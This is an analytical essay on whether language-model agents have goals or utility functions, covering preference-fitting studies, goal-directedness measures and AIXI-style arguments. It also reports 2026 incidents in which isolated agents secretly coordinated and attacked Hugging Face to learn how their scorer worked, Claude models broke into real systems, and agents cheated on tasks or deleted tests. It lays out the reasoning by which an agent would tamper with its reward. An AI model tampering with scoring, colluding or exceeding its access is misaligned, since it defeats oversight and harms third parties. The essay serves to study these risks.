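Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test. It could be maximizing the share of tests that pass, or it could be maximizing a utility function that gives 1 to deleting that file at that moment and 0 to anything else. Anyone can write a function of the second kind for any behaviour, even random typing, so knowing that an agent maximizes some utility function doesn't help predict what it will do. This triviality problem is worst for utilities over whole histories, such as those Wyeth and Hutter gave AIXI, because a history includes the agent's own actions.

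Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove a precise version of this problem for language models. A model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $u_i$ and picks it with probability proportional to $e^{u_i/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. Adding random noise from a particular distribution to each score and picking the token with the highest total gives the same probabilities. Economists call this a random utility model and read the scores as utilities. Every language model that samples this way fits this description, even an untrained one, as long as each prompt may have its own scores. The description can fail only if the scores must stay the same when the prompt changes, for example when two options swap places.

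A useful test therefore has to restrict the candidate functions. It can exclude functions that depend on the agent's own actions, or require a single function to predict choices that were not used to fit it. It can also penalize complicated functions, as Orseau and colleagues did in 2018 with a Solomonoff prior over utilities.

### Utilities fitted to pairwise choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer. They asked each question with the descriptions in both orders and sampled several answers to get a probability for each choice.

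They then assigned each outcome $o$ a utility that varies from one choice to the next, with mean $\mu(o)$ and variance $\sigma^2(o)$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{s}\right),\qquad s^2=\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. If the mean for $x$ is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and each outcome has only two adjustable numbers, so a good fit to new pairs is not guaranteed.

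The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if answers were chosen by coin flip. The utilities of lotteries also came closer to the expected utilities of their outcomes, even when the prompt described an uncertain event without stating its probability. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have developed value systems, some of them unwelcome. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

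One of their results fits the ideal models less well. GPT-4o discounted delayed payments hyperbolically, as people tend to, rather than exponentially, as formal models usually assume. An agent that discounts this way may plan to pass up a payment in month 12 for a larger one in month 13, then take the smaller payment when month 12 arrives.

Experiments with money have also had mixed results. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) found that models satisfied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from a sure payment to a gamble once the gamble's expected value was higher. But it also strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance, which maximizes expected utility only if the agent believes the unknown chance is below 50%.

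Buchanan and Foster instead made twelve models choose between investments by answering with a single token, without reasoning first. All twelve were risk averse. They ranked investments consistently and rejected those with a lower return and higher risk. But moving an option to another position could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with Tak's results, but a model that is risk neutral when it reasons and risk averse when it doesn't would have two utility functions for money.

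### Whether the preferences motivate anything

A goal should affect more than answers to questions about preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. The study first fitted utilities in four domains. Three were about saving lives and compared people by religion, people by nationality, and animals by species. The fourth was about government policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every domain.

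The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text was chosen as the best. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three language models compared texts from the two versions in 8,400 pairs, without seeing the promised outcomes. Further comparisons changed something else in the prompt.

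| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first, ties excluded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The fitted preferences had no detectable effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The appeal for effort improved the writing in 25 of them, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement. Offering high-utility outcomes also produced no better writing than offering nothing. This counts against the explanation that a model might try equally hard for high- and low-ranked outcomes because, in three domains, even the low-ranked outcome saves lives.

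A model might not believe that a sponsor exists. An agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to work for a fictional reward, so its utilities could be real and still have no effect here. Disbelief alone doesn't explain why harmful outcomes lowered quality, though training against assisting with harm might. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which preferences predicted models' donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Fitted utilities may therefore predict which outcomes a model picks or recommends in other situations, but not how well it does a job.

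### Small steps and dollar amounts

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) looked for inconsistency in how models choose among closely related outcomes. They took statements from the list of Mazeika and colleagues and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable. They then removed ambiguous ladders, which left 100. Sixteen model configurations compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, repeating each comparison 20 times. A model should choose version 5 over an unrelated statement at least as often as it chooses version 4 over that statement, because version 5 is more desirable. A curve of seven win rates passes if it never falls from one version to the next.

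On average, only 59.5% of the curves passed. In direct comparisons, the models chose the better version 97% of the time, so misunderstanding the ladders does not explain the failures. A model's choices can thus form a cycle, with version 5 chosen over version 4, version 4 over the unrelated statement, and the unrelated statement over version 5. Even so, a simple formula based on a version's position in the ladder predicted held-out choices well. Given one choice that the ladder statement won and one that it lost, the formula rated a win more likely in the one it won 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when the positions were shuffled.

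The pass rate is an imperfect measure of coherence because a model that ignored the differences between versions would produce a flat curve and score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, and its average curve was notably flat. Comparisons between configurations of the same model are more informative. Reasoning raised the score in five of six cases, most for GPT-5.4 Nano, from 25.3% to 58.2%. Size had no consistent effect, since GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full-sized GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning.

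In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' judgments about amounts of money are consistent. They gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences, then asked how much this person would pay for an item and how far one offer's price would have to change to make it as attractive as another. For example, a model might answer that the person would pay up to $400 for flight A and $500 for flight B. If A costs $220 and B costs $360, A leaves the person $180 better off and B $140, so B would have to be $40 cheaper to be as attractive as A. If the model instead answers $90, no single set of dollar values reproduces all three answers.

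Ford and colleagues fitted the best possible set of values to each model's average answers. The remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotel rooms. For every model, the errors were larger than random variation could explain, so repeating the questions would not remove them. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the results are evidence about how a model represents utility rather than about its own goals. People also answer such questions inconsistently, and the study had no human participants for comparison.

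### Why all of these findings can hold

A utility function can predict 94% of choices and still fail these later tests. Held-out accuracy is how often the function correctly predicts which option the model chooses in pairs it was not fitted to. Most random pairs are far apart in utility, so small errors seldom change the prediction. But neighbouring versions on a ladder are close together, so a slight effect of wording can reverse their order.

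The ladder test also gives each curve many chances to fail, because seven versions form 21 pairs and one reversed pair is enough for the curve to fail. If each pair had an independent 2.4% chance of being out of order, 40% of curves would fail, which is about the share that did. This failure rate is compatible with a cycle rate below 1% among triples drawn from 500 unrelated outcomes.

Dollar amounts are an even stricter test, because a ranking doesn't determine the distances between outcomes. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 give the same order as 1, 2 and 10, but an agent with the first set is indifferent between the middle outcome and a coin flip between the other two, while an agent with the second set prefers the coin flip. Buchanan and Foster found that within single models, the order of preferences was fairly stable but their strength was not.

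The evidence therefore supports an approximate ranking that predicts a model's answers within one question format, but not a single utility function that also determines amounts and effort. A looser theory of choice might fit the evidence better.

### Perturbed utility maximization

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, use a model from economics that allows an agent to choose somewhat randomly. After seeing input $x$, a perturbed utility maximizer chooses its action probabilities $q(x)$ by solving

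$$q(x)\in\arg\max_{\lambda}\left\{\sum_a \lambda_a\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x)\,u(a,\theta)-C(\lambda)\right\}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown state of the world, $P$ is the agent's belief about it, $\lambda$ ranges over probability distributions over actions, and $C$ is a strictly convex cost. With one common choice of $C$, the agent chooses an action with expected utility 1 over one with expected utility 0 about 73% of the time. If $C$ is instead the distance from a default policy, the objective resembles the one used in much of the training after pretraining.

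The utility $u$ may depend on the action and the state but not on the input. Otherwise the triviality problem would return, because a function could assign utility 1 to whatever the agent did on each input. With this restriction, Yamin and colleagues prove that a model's choices and stated probabilities are compatible with some agent of this kind exactly when two conditions hold, both of which a tester can check without knowing the utilities. For this exact equivalence, $C$ need only be convex.

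The first condition is that the stated probability reflects all the information about the state that the agent uses to choose. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 patients and clears the other 60. If its choices among these patients are random, about 12 of the 40 should be ill. If 20 are, the model has used information that its stated probability left out. The second condition is that as the stated probability of illness rises, the choices shift towards actions worth relatively more when the patient is ill.

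The researchers tested four model configurations on four diagnostic tasks, with 200 patients in each. A model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer, and it stated its probability in a separate session. The information condition failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, but by different amounts. Adding the model's action to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The improvement was clearly above zero in eight of the 16 cases. The models' choices shifted in the required direction in nine cases, six more were compatible with a weaker version of that requirement, and one violated even the weaker version.

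These failures are evidence against the stated probabilities at least as much as against the theory of choice. A model could be a perturbed utility maximizer whose actual beliefs differ from those it reports. But if testers can assign the model any beliefs and any utilities, little behavior could refute the theory. Yamin and colleagues also warn that passing both conditions would not rule out deliberate misreporting.

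### Two measures of goal-directedness

Instead of asking whether an agent has a utility function, a tester can propose one and measure how well it explains the agent's behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base their measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps to predict it. For a proposed utility $U$ and an agent's policy $\pi$, they calculate

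$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi_\beta(D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

The sum runs over the agent's decisions $D$, each with $|D|$ options. The policy $\pi_\beta$ is a noisy maximizer of $U$, with $\beta$ setting how reliably it picks the better option. The score is how much better this noisy maximizer predicts the agent than a uniform guess does. (The formula is for environments where the agent sees the full state.)

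In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best noisy maximizer does the same, and the average natural logarithm of its predictions is $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2=-0.50$. Guessing left or right with equal probability gives $-0.69$, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese or always avoided it would get the maximum score of 0.69, since neither pattern is likely to be an accident.

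The goal-directedness score depends on which variables the utility function $U$ may refer to. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility over its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would be pointless. Testing a coding agent requires a utility over files or test results instead. Even then, a low score may mean only that the tester proposed the wrong goal, and the score can change when the agent encounters new situations. Their experiments used small grid worlds rather than language models.

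A weak agent that tries hard gets a low score on this measure. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability by comparing an agent's reward with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual reward}-\text{reward from random actions}}{\text{reward from full use of abilities}-\text{reward from random actions}}.$$

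In one test of goal-directedness, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes with a noisy instrument. Two blocks picked at random have an average total height of 15 cm. Suppose a model choosing from five blocks would average 17.4 cm if it measured as well as it could, but its towers actually average 16.6 cm. Its goal-directedness is $(16.6-15)/(17.4-15)$, or about 0.67. A less capable model whose best possible average was 16.6 cm would score 1 for the same towers.

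To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues gave it each part of the task separately and simulated the results of combining them. In March and April 2025, they tested eight models on this task and three others, which involved dividing blocks into two equal towers. Most models scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but then measured each block only once. A motivating prompt helped only somewhat.

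The models ranked in a similar order on all four tasks, and this order roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the measure captures a stable property of a model. The measure works only for tasks that divide naturally into parts, and it assumes that the parts demand less effort than the whole. It also covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model trained to finish quickly could get a low score because it successfully pursued that other goal.

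### The observer's part in goals

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese or just something to eat, and its path fits all three. The tester chooses one of these descriptions before measuring anything. With two mice, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and they recommend studying agents in realistic simulations without first assigning them goals.

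One paper argues that researchers are unlikely to find goals by looking inside networks. Its experiments used up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks, and a classifier given a network's weights could not tell which task it had learned. Different weights can implement the same goal, and part of what makes something a goal may lie outside the system.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial reply based on a network's activity rather than its weights. The language model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in a maze described in text. Reflecting or rotating the maze did not significantly change its performance. When the model needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17%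 of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress from text about games.

They also trained a small network to reconstruct a map of the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to the reconstructed map. Some failures may therefore come from mistaken beliefs about the maze rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. But in an open maze, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so even a random move would pass this check fairly often. Changing the activity at a single layer did not alter the model's moves, and it is still unclear whether the model uses the decoded map.

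This work doesn't settle the objection, because the prompt stated the goal. The researchers decoded where the model located the goal square, not what it was trying to achieve. A better answer is that these measures can depend on the tester's choices without being arbitrary. Once testers agree on the variables and the candidate utilities, they will get the same score from the same behaviour, and new behaviour can prove their predictions wrong. MacDermott and colleagues already describe their score as the evidence provided by a chosen set of variables. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

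### The notion of a goal that fits best

A noisy maximizer of a goal stated in the prompt fits the data best of these notions. It is a perturbed utility maximizer whose utility covers the outcomes of the current task, and it allows for models that misjudge facts, skip measurements or are drawn to a useless key. A permanent utility function over states of the world predicts answers to forced choices, but Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that models work towards the outcomes it ranks highly. Models might still have other kinds of lasting goals that a test based on a list of outcomes and a sponsor's promise fails to reveal.

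Describing a language-model agent in terms of utility functions and goals is useful under fairly narrow conditions. The tester has to choose the outcome variables in advance and exclude the agent's own actions from them. The difference in utility between options must be larger than the effect of a change in wording, and the prompt format and reasoning setting must stay the same between fitting and prediction. The tester also needs evidence of the agent's beliefs beyond the probabilities it reports.

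A tester could apply this to the agent that deleted the failing test. One candidate utility is the share of visible tests that pass, and another is the share of hidden tests that pass, which measures whether the program works. The tester would give the agent many repositories in which the two conflict, fit a noisy maximizer of each to half of the results, and compare their predictions on the other half. If the visible-test utility predicted better, the tester could reasonably expect the agent to delete tests in similar repositories. None of the theorems ensures that the same utility would still predict the agent's behaviour with a different scaffold or kind of request.

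## Whether deployed agents behave as the ideal models predict

Even if a utility function fits an agent's behaviour now, further training may change the agent. In July 2026 AIXI Labs, a new AI safety organization whose founders include Cole Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar, said it believes that agents "converge towards some version of AIXI" as they grow more powerful, provided they plan over long horizons and keep learning by reinforcement during deployment. If so, AIXI will describe future agents increasingly well, even though its optimality theorem does not apply to any of them.

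### How much the convergence claim says

Most language-model agents have fixed weights, so they do not go on learning in this way. In the discussion below the announcement, a member of AIXI Labs nevertheless called language models the best known approximation of AIXI, and said the organization wants to develop the theory for understanding them. It does not intend to promote training that would make them more like AIXI, and if anything expects to argue against it.

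The founders say the convergence claim needs more rigor. They are unsure what path agents take towards AIXI and how close the agents come to it. They don't know how to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve, or how limits on computation and model size affect the preference for simple hypotheses. They also ask how an ideal predictor should treat the missing probability in Solomonoff's mixture, and whether some other limit-computable predictor is better.

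Wyeth provisionally takes what he calls a "modest stance", which doesn't require convergence. He treats AIXI as the smallest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning a superintelligence. The founders argue that textbook reinforcement learning assumes there are no catastrophic traps, which are mistakes an agent can never recover from, while AIXI's environments include them. This is a reason to study AIXI, but it gives no basis for predicting how trained agents will behave.

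The words "some version" also make the convergence claim weaker than it sounds. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that for any computable policy, there is a "dogmatic" universal prior that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the rewards it expects don't fall too close to zero. For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the prior gives 99% of its weight to hypotheses in which any departure from the policy yields 0 reward forever. AIXI then expects at most 0.01 per cycle from departing, so it keeps to the policy while it expects more than that from following it. Because it doesn't depart, it never finds evidence against its belief, like the self-predicting agent that never leaves its routine.

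A language-model agent with a fixed random seed follows a computable policy, so a version of AIXI with a suitable prior behaves exactly as that agent does, provided rewards are steady. The convergence claim can therefore predict behaviour only if it also specifies which priors training leads to.

### Why an ideal agent would intervene in its reward

People most often take the ideal model to predict that an advanced agent will interfere with the process that supplies its reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an idealized agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. If people send it a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the world, it may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

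Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a thought experiment in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the world is. An agent sees the number through a camera, and its designers have it choose actions that maximize the number. So far, the agent's rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number that reached the camera. The agent can find out which one determines its reward by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera.

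Whether this experiment is worth its cost depends on the agent's horizon. Suppose the box normally reads 0.5, and the agent spends one cycle holding up a paper marked 1. It neglects its work during that cycle, so the box drops to 0. If the box determines the reward, the agent loses 0.5 once and removes the paper. If the camera does, the agent gains 0.5 in this cycle and in every later one, because it can leave the paper there. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the camera and $m$ the number of cycles left, including this one. The experiment pays if

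$$0.5\,p\,m \;>\; 0.5\,(1-p), \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad m>\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The agent needs more than nine cycles when $p=0.1$ and about a million when $p$ is one in a million. Because the reward does come through the camera, the experiment rules out the box, and from then on the agent works only to control what the camera sees.

The argument rests on several assumptions, which Cohen and Hutter consider plausible:

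- The agent plans rationally to maximize reward over a long future.
- It can think of both explanations and has no strong built-in conviction that the box is the right one.
- It is able to intervene, and can test the explanations without risking much reward.

They also predict catastrophe, arguing that because more energy can always make the camera a little safer, the agent would compete with people for all the energy on Earth. This conclusion is far stronger than that of the power-seeking theorems, and it requires two more assumptions: that an agent can gain so much power, and that advanced agents would defeat people in a contest for it.

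Designers can try to make one of the assumptions false. Cohen and colleagues discuss several approaches, including short horizons, imitation of people and aversion to risk, and raise concerns about each. Golden Handcuffs, which Cohen later designed with Ebtekar, makes an agent wary of anything new. An agent's incentive to tamper with its reward also depends on how it evaluates its plans. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses this incentive with causal influence diagrams, which graph how an agent's decisions affect other variables and its reward. For example, an agent that scores imagined futures with its present reward function has nothing to gain from replacing that function with one that gives higher rewards.

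For a coding agent, the box corresponds to whether the program works, and the camera to the test suite. But the agent receives no reward during use, so the argument applies only if training has given it something like the aim of getting a high score.

### The objection that reward is only a signal

A reader of the AIXI Labs announcement found it plausible that theorists can define a sequence of long-horizon agents that converges to something like AIXI. But the reader saw little reason to believe that real AI systems, trained with popular methods, converge to it as they become more capable, because AIXI solves a different problem from the one developers have.

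AIXI maximizes reward over its whole history, while developers use reward to signal what behaviour they want. In a simple computer game, an agent too weak to cheat does exactly what its developers want by maximizing its score. An agent that still maximizes its score when this conflicts with what its developers want is a failed product.

On this view, developers settled on their current methods partly because they convey the training signal effectively. Pretraining on a shared body of data may make it easier to predict how a model will generalize, and short episodes make it easier to judge whether an attempt deserved its reward. Developers may move to longer horizons, but on this view they would do so only where the training signal remains effective. A better formal model would then be an assistance game, in which a person knows the goal and the machine must infer it from the person's behaviour.

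The founders replied to other comments but had not answered this one by mid-September 2026. The argument of Cohen and colleagues already partly answers it, because it applies generally to agents that learn their goal from observations. An agent that wants only to do what its developers intend, and treats its score as evidence of what that is, still has to decide whether the score stands for working programs or for passing tests. The reader objects that the paper's treatment of assistance games relies on a rough analogy with AIXI, which doesn't solve such games. People also know that everything they learn about others comes through their senses, yet they still learn what others want.

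Ideal and deployed agents also differ in how they come to intervene. AIXI can work out that covering the camera would increase its reward without ever having done so. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model did in training, so a model that never tampered with a test is not directly trained to tamper. This difference may shrink as models get better at planning, since a model that knows how graders work can reason about a trick it has never tried.

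### What agents did in tests

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at the safety organization Redwood Research.

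Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They soon found a way to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks, but expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked and less at stealing answers. Like the agent with the piece of paper, these agents ran experiments to find out what their score depended on. Of the incidents made public in 2026, this one comes closest to the predicted behaviour.

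Other details fit the ideal model less well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. AIXI maximizes only its own reward, so it would take such a risk only if it expected to benefit. Recruiting agents told the others they had nothing to lose, because the scorer would disqualify them anyway. An AIXI in that position would be indifferent, since neither choice would change its reward. The agents' written reasoning also included a general inclination to help their "peers", and AIXI's equation has no term for that. Finally, submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so any score would have come too late to count as a reward in the equation.

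As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents expected, and the agents could have cheated successfully within hours. Their mistake is not evidence against Bayesian reasoning, because they had inferred the check's existence from the benchmark's own paper.

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Their scope excluded earlier incidents during training, so they could not trace where the behaviour came from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to cover what motives drove such misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives.

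In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It saw no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The models took harmful steps to retrieve the secret they had been assigned to find, but they did not try to change how anyone scored them. The incidents are therefore better evidence for the worry that agents will pursue tasks recklessly than for the prediction that they will tamper with their reward.

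Anthropic also describes biased reasoning, which would violate the ideal model because AIXI's beliefs depend on its history and prior, not on which belief would be convenient. During its attack, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier context included the claim that there was no internet access, which a Bayesian would take into account.

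In a further experiment, researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It may have adjusted its beliefs to suit the task or given little weight to real harm, and we can't tell which from its actions alone. Anthropic had said in July that the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated, but it now says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote.

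It is hard to tell from these incidents how often agents misbehave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also reports that the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

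GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest current models but is at the bottom of this list, so greater capability alone does not seem to make agents more like a reward maximizer. The clustering by developer suggests that differences in training matter more, as the signalling view would predict. But a reward maximizer that recognized a test and expected to be caught would also behave well. Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than intervening in reward. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using, which harms that team but does not tamper with the scoring process.

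None of these agents was doing work for a customer. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the main model involved was an internal research prototype not intended for release. The Claude models ran without the security safeguards of the released versions, and Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Gray Swan tests publicly available models, but in scenarios it designed itself.

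### Which assumptions failed

The incident reports are more informative about the assumptions of formal models than about agents' motives.

| Assumption | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed channels between agent and environment | Found a way to reach one another that nobody had intended | Had internet access that their prompts ruled out |
| A single agent | Exchanged over 70,000 messages and files | Held: each run involved one model working alone |
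| An environment that matches its description | Some tasks were impossible | Systems described as simulated were real |

The assumption of fixed channels still holds if the agents' environment is taken to be larger than expected, because they still acted only by producing text. But the model then no longer includes the isolation that the developers were relying on. Although AIXI itself doesn't need a description of its environment, people who apply a theorem need one to check the theorem's assumptions. Anyone who had relied on the written specification of these exercises would have checked those assumptions against the wrong environment.

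The single-agent assumption also matters for oversight. During the main period of the attack on Hugging Face, 533 agents were active on the message board, and over 90% quickly joined the attack, although they recognized that it was unethical and outside their task. Wijk and colleagues also describe one agent that assigned work to hundreds of others. A reliability formula that treats each agent as an independent check would have been badly wrong in this case.

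### Why a match does not confirm the model

An agent that tampers with its scorer does what Cohen and colleagues predicted, but the tampering could have other causes. Training may have rewarded small cheats until they became a habit, or the model may take "pass this task" literally and keep trying when there is no honest way to pass. Suppose a reward maximizer would tamper in 90% of such situations and a model with the learned habit in 80%. Observing one case of tampering then multiplies the odds in favour of the reward maximizer by only 90/80, or 1.125. Selection weakens the evidence further, because an agent that quietly gives up on an impossible task is not reported as an incident.

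The explanations do predict different changes in behaviour as circumstances change. The earlier inequality implies that a planner that maximizes reward should tamper more when it has many scored tasks left, and less when testing the scorer takes a lot of resources. If tampering is a habit, it should depend more on how closely the situation resembles training. A tester could check these predictions by varying only the number of remaining tasks, in a sealed environment where tampering does no harm.

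To test convergence, researchers would have to compare agents of increasing capability and horizon with the same kind of training. The results would support AIXI Labs if agents came to favour their score over the developers' evident intention even as they got better at recognizing it, and would support the objection if they followed that intention more closely as they improved. The reader who raised the objection asked for a similar demonstration in theory, using a sequence of agents that get steadily better at an assistance game until one of them ignores the signal, as AIXI would. Gray Swan's rates can't distinguish between these outcomes, because its 20 models differ in training as well as in capability.
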